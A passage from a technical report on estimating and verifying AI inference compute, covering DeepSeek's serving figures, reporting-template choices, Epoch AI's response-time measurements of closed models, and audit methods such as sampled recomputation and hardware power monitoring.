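| Compute for parameters (FLOP) | 2.0 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²² |
| Compute for attention (FLOP) | 0.5 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.9 × 10²² |
| **Parameter method (FLOP)** | 2.5 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²² |
| Chip-hours | 18,300 | 25,200 | 43,500 |
| Assumed utilisation | 45% | 30% | |
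| **Hardware method (FLOP)** | 3.0 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²² | 5.7 × 10²² |

The totals differ by only 12%, which is partly luck. DeepSeek does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast, so using the 8-bit peak with the same utilisation rates would double the hardware figure to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The parameter figures imply utilisation of 38% in prefill and 28% in decode, measured against the 16-bit peak. This gap is smaller than Epoch AI's model suggests, mainly because the compressed cache lets the chips do more arithmetic for each byte they read. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a separate test in which a server with eight H100s handled 52,300 input tokens per second in prefill or 22,300 output tokens per second in decode. For prompts of about 2,000 tokens, the same formula gives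 utilisation of about 51% in prefill and 30% in decode, which is also a smaller gap than Epoch AI's model suggests.

DeepSeek ran inference on as many as 278 servers at the busiest time of day and moved some to research and training at night. Multiplying the peak number by 24 hours would have overstated the hardware figure by 23%. At that day's rate, inference would have taken about ten weeks to match R1's estimated training compute of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

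### Choices that a standard must fix

Two honest providers with identical traffic could still declare very different figures if the rules left the following choices open.

#### Number precision

Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, whether it uses 32-bit or 8-bit numbers, which is a sensible rule for inference too. Precision then affects only the peak speed in the hardware method, where choosing the wrong format typically makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two or four. A hardware figure close to twice or four times the parameter figure suggests this mistake. If chips use several formats at once, Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed for the smallest format and accept that the result may be too high.

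For models with 1-bit parameters, they suggest counting 0.16 FLOP per parameter in training instead of the usual six, because the arithmetic uses about a thirty-eighth of the energy. This mixes energy use with operation counts. A standard should keep the two separate and specify how to count operations that are not floating-point.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

The parameter method should count only active parameters. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP for the day, 18 times the figure from active parameters. The mistake is easy to spot in this case, because the chips could have done at most 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP at full 8-bit speed.

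The total number of parameters still affects chip-hours. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different tokens need different experts, so a large batch can require the chips to load nearly the whole model. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, a batch of 100 tokens will need about 96% of the experts. Mixture-of-experts models may therefore have low utilisation even when the records are correct.

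#### Draft models

Many providers speed up decode with a small draft model that proposes several tokens at once. The main model checks them together and keeps only those before the first one it rejects. Epoch AI gives the expected number of tokens from each check as (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α), where γ is the number proposed and α is the chance that the main model accepts each one. With five proposals and an 80% chance, the main model processes five tokens to produce about 3.4, so an estimate based on delivered tokens understates its decode compute by about a third. An 8-billion-parameter draft model for Llama 3.1 405B would add only about 2% to the compute for parameters in decode.

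Rejected drafts from speculative decoding belong in the annual total, which measures computation. Leaving them out makes the hardware figure for decode look too high. They don't make the answer better, because speculative decoding produces the same distribution of outputs as the main model would alone. The inference budget per task is meant to indicate capability, so it should exclude them.

#### Cached tokens

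If DeepSeek had counted its cached tokens as new, the estimated compute for parameters would have risen from 3.2 × 10²² to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. In the 200-step agent task, the same mistake would multiply the estimate by a hundred. A sign of this mistake is that the declared number of prefilled tokens equals the total input on customers' bills. Ignoring cached tokens completely is the opposite mistake, and it makes S too small. Tokens that the model reprocesses because the cache has expired count as new.

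#### Discarded samples

A system may generate 16 answers and show the customer only the best. All 16 should count, both in the annual total and per task, because choosing among them improves the result. A provider that used its billing records might report only a sixteenth of the output. Its serving logs would contain far more generated tokens than its bills. Answers that customers cancel halfway also use compute, but they should count only toward the annual total.

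#### Other models and tools

An agent may call a second model to search, plan or check its work. If the provider runs both models, it can apply the formula to each and add the results. If another company runs the second model, the provider knows how many tokens it bought but probably not how many active parameters the model has. The provider's hardware logs won't cover this work either, because it ran on another company's chips.

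If a task calls models run by other companies, the provider should list those tokens separately, by supplier. For annual totals, only the company that runs a model should count its compute, to avoid double counting. The company that sells the task should include every call in the budget per task. If a task takes hours but uses few tokens, some calls might be missing from the record.

Tools such as web search usually need little arithmetic compared with the model. A scientific simulation could need much more, and it produces no tokens. The simplest rule is to leave tools out of the FLOP figure and require a separate entry for any tool that uses a substantial number of chip-hours.

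### A one-page reporting template

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a small precedent. It includes a form on which providers report a "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference", to at least two significant figures, and describe the task and hardware used for the estimate. Regulators can see this information on request. The form includes this entry because the AI Act requires information about energy consumption, so the entry covers only what depends on the model itself and excludes traffic.

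The form's sample task, generating 100,000 tokens, is too vague to give comparable figures because it doesn't specify how the tokens are divided among contexts. With Llama 3.1 405B's design, generating them in one context takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while generating them in 100 contexts of 1,000 tokens each takes 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a provider could report either figure under the instructions.

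A fuller template could fit on one page. The example uses DeepSeek's day, though a provider would normally report on a year.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Service and period | V3 and R1, 27–28 February 2025 |
| Active parameters in each model | 37 billion |
| Attention design | 61 layers, 128 heads; 128 numbers per head in prefill, 512 in decode |
| New input tokens | 266 billion |
| Cached input tokens | 342 billion |
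| Generated tokens, with discarded samples and rejected drafts listed separately | 168 billion in total |
| Context length of new tokens, by band | Average of 0–10,000 in prefill; 4,989 in decode |
| Largest budget per task: input, output, samples and FLOP | For the provider to complete |
| Outside models and tools | For the provider to complete |
| Share of compute for the company's own use | For the provider to complete |
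| **FLOP by the parameter method** | 4.6–5.6 × 10²² |
| Chip-hours by type and phase | H800: 18,300 prefill, 25,200 decode |
| Utilisation and its source | 45% prefill, 30% decode; published benchmarks |
| **FLOP by the hardware method** | 5.7 × 10²²–1.1 × 10²³ |
| Main reason for any gap | Mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic |

Each range comes from varying the least certain input. In the parameter method, that is the average context length during prefill, which DeepSeek didn't publish. The low figure excludes prefill attention, and the high one is based on an average of 10,000 tokens. In the hardware method, the low figure uses the 16-bit peak and the high one uses the 8-bit peak. A single figure such as 5.1 × 10²² would hide that the parameter estimate is fairly precise while the hardware estimate is uncertain by a factor of two.

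The provider should report both ranges without averaging them, because a gap between them can reveal a mistake and help outsiders check the declaration. It should explain any gap larger than a factor of two. The largest budget per task has to come from token records alone, because a chip processes many customers' requests in the same batch.

Totals are enough for the hardware entries. Erben and colleagues advise against requiring logs from every chip, partly because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. The provider would keep the detailed records and update the form when it changed a model's design or raised the budget per task.

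## Estimating cost growth from outside the provider

Someone who can't see a provider's records can learn how a closed model's computation grows with context length by sending it prompts of different lengths and measuring the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. If doubling the length of a long prompt doubles this delay, the computation is growing roughly in proportion to length. If the delay more than doubles, some of the computation is growing faster.

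The method works because prefill accounts for most of the delay when a prompt is long. A long prompt keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, so prefill time depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic. With a short prompt, the delay mostly reflects network traffic, queues and other fixed overheads. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, these overheads add about 0.65 seconds, which is two-thirds of the delay at 50,000 tokens but less than 5% at a million.

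### Epoch AI's experiment

Epoch AI timed a total of 262 requests to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The prompts ranged from about 50,000 tokens to about 850,000 for the OpenAI models and 900,000 for the Anthropic models.

Each prompt began with the same 2,050 or so tokens, which the provider had already cached. The rest was, in order, a 16-digit number that changed with every request, text from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg, and an instruction to reply with only the word "OK". The changing number stopped the provider from reusing its cache for anything after it, so nearly the whole prompt needed fresh prefill. Epoch AI also turned off reasoning because it delays the first visible token.

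Epoch AI used the cached opening to reduce noise, because the Claude models' times varied a lot between identical requests in early tests without it. Adding it reduced the typical deviation for Sonnet at 250,000 tokens from 0.35 seconds to 0.11. Epoch AI suspects that a shared opening leads the provider to send every request to the same group of machines, but can't confirm this.

Epoch AI sent the requests one at a time, in blocks that contained one prompt of each length in random order. If the service slowed down for a minute, the slowdown was therefore about as likely to affect short prompts as long ones. The analysis also gave each block its own baseline. Epoch AI then fitted the curve

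time = a + bx + cx²,

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens and time is in seconds. The constant a covers the fixed overheads, b the work that grows in proportion to length, and c the work that grows with its square.

| Model | Requests | a | b | c | 95% interval for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
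| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |

The coefficients come from a Student-t regression, which gives unusually slow requests less weight. The intervals come from repeating a similar method 5,000 times on random selections of whole blocks.

The delay for Terra and Sol clearly includes a term that grows with the square of prompt length. A straight line fits their data so badly that it implies a negative delay for very short prompts.

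Significance tests find no evidence of curvature for Sonnet or Opus (p is about 0.7 for both), but Sonnet's interval is much narrower. At the top of Sonnet's interval, the quadratic part would make up only about a tenth of the length-dependent time at a million tokens. Opus's interval is wide enough that this share could be 44%, nearly as much as Sol's 47%. Epoch AI calls the Opus result inconclusive, and the Opus estimate of c falls from 1.6 to −0.2 if the blocks don't have separate baselines.

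#### Three ways to treat the noise

Random delays could produce false curvature if they happened to affect the longest prompts most. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with two other models of the noise. Stochastic-frontier regression assumes that every request has some extra delay, such as queueing, in addition to ordinary measurement error. A spike-plus-contention model is similar but allows some requests to have no extra delay.

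All three methods give the same shape for each curve. For Terra, the two alternative methods give ranges for c of 6.65 to 8.55 and 6.27 to 8.85. For Sonnet, they give a range of zero to about one. Neither alternative allows negative values of c, so Sonnet's lower bound of zero results from the method.

The results could still be skewed if a provider was running its service unusually during the test. If the blocks followed each other without a break, the measurements took about 4 minutes for Sol and 12 for Sonnet. Sol's interval is also based on only five blocks, and Opus's on six.

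### Reading Terra's curve

At a million tokens, Terra's linear part takes 5.54 seconds and its quadratic part takes 8.03, so the quadratic part makes up 59% of the time that depends on length. At 100,000 tokens, it makes up only 13%. The two parts are equal at x = b/c = 5.54/8.03, or about 690,000 tokens. This length is the response-time equivalent of the crossover length calculated from a model's design.

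A model with a steeper curve isn't necessarily slower. At a million tokens, the fits give 14.2 seconds for Terra compared with 13.4 for Sonnet, and 22.6 for Sol compared with 23.7 for Opus. Within the context windows these companies offer, the curved and straight lines reach nearly the same times.

The difference would matter more at longer context lengths. Epoch AI extended the curves to ten million tokens, where 10,000 more tokens would add 1.66 seconds for Terra, compared with 0.22 seconds at one million. For Sonnet, it assumed a straight line, so the same 10,000 tokens would add 0.13 seconds at any length. Epoch AI describes this as a stress test. It shouldn't be read as a forecast, because the data stop below a million tokens and a provider would probably change its system before offering a window ten times as long. The straight line also favors Sonnet. If c were at the top of its interval,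 the total delay at ten million tokens would be almost twice as long.

### Later OpenAI models

Epoch AI has since added three models. It published b and c for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, it published c and the fitted times at about 50,000 and 850,000 tokens, from which readers can calculate b.

| Model | b | c | Quadratic share at 1 million tokens | Length at which the parts are equal |
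|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.5 | 11.6 | 36% | 1.8 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9.6 | 11.7 | 55% | 0.8 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.7 | 4.8 | 29% | 2.5 million |

GPT-6 Astra's c (interval 8.62 to 16.24) is higher than Terra's, but its quadratic share is much smaller because Astra also does more work per token at every length. An evaluator who compared only c would wrongly conclude that Astra's cost rises more steeply.

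GPT-6.1 Sol's quadratic coefficient is 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's. The newer model is slower on short prompts (2.34 seconds versus 1.32 at 50,000 tokens) but faster on long ones (15.1 seconds versus 17.4 at 850,000 tokens). Their timing curves cross at about 550,000 tokens.

Part of that comparison may be unfair, because customers can turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Sol but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. A little hidden reasoning before the word "OK" could explain the extra second on short prompts. It would not easily explain the lower c, because the time needed to generate a fixed number of reasoning tokens grows at most linearly with context length. OpenAI probably changed either the model or the way it serves long prompts, but we can't tell which from response times.

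By early December 2026, Epoch AI had not published fits for the models released in November, including GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2. These models may not behave like their predecessors, given the change from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Why time is not FLOP

A provider can hide quadratic growth in compute by using more chips for long requests. If a model's prefill compute is purely quadratic in prompt length, a prompt four times as long requires 16 times as much arithmetic. If the provider also uses four times as many chips, the prompt takes only four times as long to process, and an outsider would see response time grow linearly with prompt length. Response time can also grow faster than compute if the provider makes long prompts wait in a slower queue.

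A faster response can even cost more. In its earlier work on inference economics, Epoch AI calculates that a provider could quadruple a model's speed by doubling the cost per token, if communication delays between chips didn't limit the speed.

Converting seconds to total FLOP also requires knowing the number of chips. If eight H100s worked on Terra's million-token prompt for 14 seconds at 50% utilisation, they did about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while 64 would have done about 4.5 × 10¹⁷. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which estimate is closer, or whether the chips were H100s.

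Other distortions are smaller. Uploading and tokenizing the prompt take time proportional to its length, so b includes some work outside the model and the quadratic share looks slightly too small. The chips may also do attention arithmetic at a different speed from the model's other arithmetic.

The test also covers only prefill of new text. It doesn't measure how much longer each output token takes as the context grows, or how much memory the cache uses. For an agent that mostly rereads a cached history, these can matter more than prefill.

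### Long-prompt surcharges

Some providers charge more per token for long prompts, which may indicate what those prompts cost to serve. GPT-5.6 Sol, like GPT-6 Astra, has a surcharge above 272,000 input tokens. It doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, which also gives the threshold. Anthropic charges a flat rate. These pricing differences seem to match the response times well, since the surcharge applies to the models with curved response-time lines and not to those with straight ones.

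The size of the surcharge is also plausible for very long prompts. Sol's length-dependent time per token is 1.8 times as long at a million tokens as at 50,000, but only 1.2 times as long at 300,000, where customers already pay double. The price of a prompt jumps from $1.09 to $2.18 when its length passes the boundary, while the compute hardly changes.

Other cases suggest that surcharges depend heavily on commercial decisions:

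- Anthropic's flat rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 replaced a surcharge of up to 100% above 200,000 tokens on the same two models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows*.
- OpenAI applies the same multipliers to GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, although Luna costs a hundredth as much per token as Astra, and Astra's measured curve has a different shape from Sol's.
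- OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card* warns that long contexts may cost extra, but makes an exception for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT account. How a customer signs in has no effect on the arithmetic.
- Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists double the input price and 1.5 times the output price for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens, the same multipliers that OpenAI uses. The Gemini 4 models have one rate for all lengths.

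The move from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol is a useful test because the measured curve changed. Standard input and output prices stayed at $2 and $10 per million tokens while c fell by 59%. But the price of cached input halved from $0.20 to $0.10, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). A design that made old context cheaper to store and read could explain both changes, but they could also be a coincidence.

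Something similar happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a 60% cut in the price of cached input and a 20% cut for new input and output. Mynavi News lists the new rates as applying to prompts under 272,000 tokens, so OpenAI seems to have kept that boundary. That makes the model a good candidate for new timing tests, but we can infer very little from the price cut about what those tests would find.

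### Open models as a reference

If a model's weights are published, outsiders can calculate the growth from the N, L and d of its design instead of inferring it from prices or delays. They can therefore use open models to check which designs are compatible with a closed model's response times.

At a million tokens, the quadratic term would make up 84% of the compute in a model with Llama 3.1 405B's design. In Qwen3.5, where only one layer in four has full attention, it makes up 88%, because the model uses so few parameters per token. If time were proportional to FLOP, the quadratic term's share would be well below both figures in all the OpenAI models that Epoch AI tested. Their designs probably limit full attention too, and describing them simply as quadratic would be misleading.

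Sonnet's result is more surprising. Epoch AI infers that full attention contributes much less to long-context processing in Claude than in GPT, and mentions hybrids such as Qwen3.5 as one way developers achieve this. But Qwen3.5's two terms are equal at 138,000 tokens, while Sonnet's interval implies that its terms become equal at about nine million tokens or more. Replacing three-quarters of the full-attention layers, as Qwen3.5 does, would not be enough to produce that result. The timing data are consistent with Sonnet using sparse attention or sliding windows throughout, or with Anthropic assigning more chips to longer prompts.

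An evaluator could narrow this down by running the same test on an open model, using a fixed set of chips. If the fitted crossover were twice the calculated one, for example, the evaluator would know roughly how far time and FLOP diverge on that hardware. The correction might not apply to a closed model on different chips, but using it would be better than assuming no divergence.

### Energy per request

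Energy per request, measured at several prompt lengths, would be better evidence than response times of how computation grows with prompt length. Energy adds up across all the chips that work on a request, so a provider can't hide the extra work by spreading it over more chips.

The best-known figures give the energy used by a typical request. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. Neither figure came with the length of the request, so they can't be used to estimate how energy use grows with context length.

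Energy figures are also hard to convert into FLOP. An H100 drawing its rated 700 watts would use 0.24 watt-hours, Google's figure for Gemini, in about 1.2 seconds. At 10% to 50% utilisation, it would do between 1.2 × 10¹⁴ and 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in that time. But Google runs Gemini on its own chips, and its figure includes cooling and idle machines, so the true number could easily lie outside this range. The figure is still useful as a rough check on the compute for an ordinary short request.

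### Combining the evidence

An estimate of growth should rely mainly on response times, because they are the only one of these measurements that an outsider can repeat on a closed model at any chosen length. A new test should run on several days and at different hours. It should also include prompts just below and just above any price boundary, in case the provider serves them differently. Without those prompts, a sudden jump in response time at the boundary could be mistaken for curvature in a smooth fit. Epoch AI tested the OpenAI models at 250,000 and 275,000 tokens, which would allow such a check.

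More data would be affordable, since one block of the Opus test contains 3.15 million input tokens and costs about $16 at the list price of $5 per million. The uncertainty should shrink with the square root of the number of blocks, so running 96 blocks instead of six should reduce it from about ±8 to ±2. That would cost around $1,500 and would show whether Opus is as close to linear as Sonnet.

The next step would be to compare the fitted curve with open designs, after correcting for the difference between time and FLOP on known hardware. Prices are most useful as a signal to test again, because a new surcharge or a large cut in the price of cached input may mean the provider has changed something. Energy figures can show when an estimate for short requests is wildly wrong.

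With enough blocks, an evaluator can expect to measure the curvature of response times to within 15% to 20%, as Epoch AI did for Terra and Sol. The growth in compute is less certain, because timing can't rule out that the provider adds chips as prompts get longer. A clear curve is fairly good evidence of superlinear compute, especially if it appears on different days, but a straight line is weaker evidence of linear compute.

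The total FLOP for a request is much less certain than how it grows with context length. A million-token prompt takes about 18 times as much compute with Llama 3.1 405B's design as with Qwen3.5's, and a closed model could lie outside that range. An outside estimate made without knowing the number of active parameters or the number of chips could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

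## Verifying a declared figure

An outside estimate of total compute can be wrong by a factor of ten, so a regulator that needs the total has to ask the provider for it and check the answer. A declaration can contain up to four statements, and each needs different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence that would establish it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model served is the one declared | Outputs that match a rerun of the declared model, or a certificate from secure hardware | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public |
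| The inference budget per task is as declared | Signed limits in the interface and logs that group requests by task | The provider; customers have records of their own tasks |
| Aggregate inference compute is as declared | Token logs that agree with chip-hours and energy use | The provider, and the cloud company if the chips are rented |
| Nothing large is undeclared | Lists of large cloud customers, chip sales, sensor readings, reports from staff | Cloud companies, chip sellers, employees and governments |

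*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checking the uses an operator declares from ruling out undeclared ones. Ruling out undeclared use is harder, because an operator can't prove from its own records that those records are complete.

### Two estimates that should agree

The least intrusive check compares the provider's two estimates, one from token records and one from chip-hours. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, while accepting that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They also suggest asking for the inputs behind each estimate and making a third estimate from energy use.

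The tenfold limit was proposed for training and fits inference less well. It is too strict for a provider that assumes a standard utilisation rate, since software alone can change the chip-hours a hundredfold, and too loose for one that has measured its utilisation. The two estimates for DeepSeek's day of service differed by only about a factor of two, even with the less favourable choice of peak speed. A tenfold limit also allows an error as large as the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

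Agreement between the two estimates doesn't rule out fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to both. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

### Records held by cloud companies

If a provider rents its chips from a cloud company, that company has separate records of their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion to Ansari's paper on inference, reports that cloud companies already collect data on the core indicators a regulator would need.

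In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how an audit could work under American export controls. The cloud company would gather allocation logs and billing records for each large customer and use the hardware method to estimate that customer's compute. It would check the estimate against the chip-hours billed and report to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year. They rate the method as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

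For inference, these records give a firm upper limit on compute but only a rough idea of how much was used. Suppose a provider rents 10,000 H100s for six months. At full speed, the chips could do 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 10% utilisation and 7.9 × 10²⁵ at 50%, and the cloud company may not know which is closer.

A customer can also rent from several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald think these companies would need to share data, as banks do to detect fraud. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need cooperation from other governments. As an alternative, they suggest that AI providers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. This helps less when the provider and the cloud company are closely tied or are the same firm.

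Cloud companies can also help find undeclared use. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring them to identify customers whose compute exceeds a certain level, much as banks must do under money-laundering rules. Regulators could combine those names with a map of large clusters, drawn from company announcements, chip sales and mandatory reports.

The revoked Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. That threshold is too high to detect large-scale inference, because a cluster a tenth of that size would do nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 30% utilisation.

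Employees may know about a cluster that isn't in anyone's records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

### Signed limits and audit logs

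Cloud records don't group requests by task, so verifying a budget per task requires other evidence. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set for a single call, backed by signed interface specifications and audit-grade logs. The specifications would commit the provider to a limit, and auditors could use the logs to check whether the service kept to it. Both would have to cover whole tasks as well as single calls.

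Much of the data needed to verify a declared figure already exists. Ansari reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count the tokens in each request, with separate figures for reasoning and cached tokens. Anthropic and Google also sign parts of a model's reasoning so that they can detect changes if a customer sends it back in a later request. These signatures don't yet let an outsider verify where a record came from.

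A signature shows that nobody has altered a record since the provider signed it, but not that the record was accurate. An auditor could test its accuracy by buying tasks at the highest setting and comparing the logs with the bills and the results. The test requests should look like ordinary ones. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking models that run across many independent computers, sends its checks through the same interface and in the same format as live requests, so the computers can't tell them apart.

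Logs also expire. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and retains no content for some approved customers. Billing records would still contain token counts, but an auditor arriving at the end of the year might find no text to recompute from. Sampling therefore has to take place throughout the year.

### Recomputing a random sample

An auditor can test whether a record is true by rerunning the request on the declared model. This check is useful even when nobody intends to deceive. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool use matched that of a reference version by only 61% to 72%. It also cites a bug that degraded Anthropic's service for weeks before anyone detected it.

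Exact agreement is hard to achieve because computers round numbers as they add them, and different chips and software add them in different orders. Karvonen and colleagues' method allows for these small differences. With safeguards against later changes to the records, an audit could work as follows:

1. The provider stores each request's input, output and settings, along with the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during generation.
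2. It gives the auditor a hash of each record, a short code that would change if anyone edited the record.
3. The auditor picks records at random and obtains them from the provider.
4. The auditor runs each input and output together through the declared model in a single prefill pass, which is faster than generating the output again.
5. At each position, the auditor compares the recorded token with the one the model would have chosen using the same seed, and scores any difference.
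6. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a limit set from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, mostly allowing a false-positive rate of 1%. Honest reruns matched on more than 98% of tokens. When the provider's copy of a model stored its parameters as 4-bit numbers instead of the declared 16-bit ones, 300 output tokens were enough to detect the change almost perfectly. Detecting a smaller change, an 8-bit key-value cache, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A slight change in the randomness setting was hard to detect in the largest model when the auditor's chips differed from the provider's, but not when they matched.

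This method adds no computation for the provider. In a more sensitive version, the provider also saves compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit model. The fingerprints take up less than half a byte per token on matching chips. In the hardest case, with different chips, they needed 30 bytes per token to reach the highest accuracy.

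#### Exact recomputation

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the rounding differences are usually predictable. If the auditor knows the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the provider divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together, a rerun can match every bit, and the auditor's verdict is a simple pass or fail. Of these details, only the number of requests processed together normally changes during service, and recording it takes one extra integer per step.

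The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip for the main building blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or other manufacturers' chips, and a few low-precision formats gave results that varied unpredictably.

Exact recomputation also helps check aggregate compute. The number of requests processed together often affects the rounding, so a rerun can reveal that a chip was doing more work than its records show. This doesn't work under all conditions, and Cankaya suggests that providers might have to use software that keeps the effect visible.

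#### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of records that are false | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of requests if that total is much larger than the sample, so a provider with a billion requests needs no more checks than one with a million. In Cankaya's example, 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of detecting false records that make up 0.1% of the total.

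The formula assumes that the check makes no mistakes. With a 1% false-positive rate, 3,200 separate checks would flag about 32 accurate records along with the three false ones. Statistical matching is therefore better at finding a deviation that affects the whole service, such as running the wrong model. An auditor looking for rare false records needs exact recomputation or a second check of every flagged record.

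Giving every request equal weight can also mislead an auditor who is checking compute. In the uneven mix of requests described earlier, the longest 1% account for about 78% of the compute. A uniform random sample of 300 requests would include about three of them, whereas a sample of the same size drawn in proportion to compute would include about 234.

Recomputing short requests takes little compute. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens would take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. An H100 running at half its peak speed could do this in about two hours. The estimate leaves out attention, which is reasonable at 6,000 tokens but not at a million. Recomputing a single million-token request to a model with Llama 3.1 405B's design would take 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than the estimate for all 3,200 short requests.

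Sampling can test only the records that exist. To find missing records, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

#### Checking a model without its weights

Recomputation requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. An auditor could do the recomputation on the provider's premises, or the provider could supply a cryptographic proof that the declared model produced an output.

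Such proofs are still slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation from an earlier method, which would take about 41 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random part of the calculation. For a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, one inference took about 13.9 hours from start to verified proof, after 5.4 hours of setup. Checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights. But the proof covered only five of the calculation's 163 parts, and 3,200 inferences at that speed would take one machine about five years.

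### Monitoring built into or attached to hardware

Some processors can run a model in an enclave, an area isolated from whoever operates the machine, and issue a signed statement of what they have loaded. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft Azure service already runs a language model this way. The service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions. This is good evidence of which model is running, but to check the total compute, a regulator would also need a trusted token counter inside the enclave.

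Sensors outside the chip can help find undeclared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a clamp-on probe to record the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. A detector built only from recordings of inference and idling flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when the training was disguised. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had noted that nobody had systematically tested this kind of classification against deliberate evasion, so the November result is progress.

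The method depends on an accurate and complete recording of the declared work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a large data centre would need a way to combine or filter them. Kimpson tested only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters.

A meter for a whole building would be less intrusive. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), such a meter detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator wasn't trying to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The methods in both studies look for training among workloads declared as inference. They could help confirm that a cluster only serves customers, but they don't measure how many tokens it processes.

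Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that operators could probably get around both built-in and external monitoring until researchers made substantial progress. They were considering governments determined to conceal violations, which is a harder case than a company that mostly complies.

### How ready the methods are

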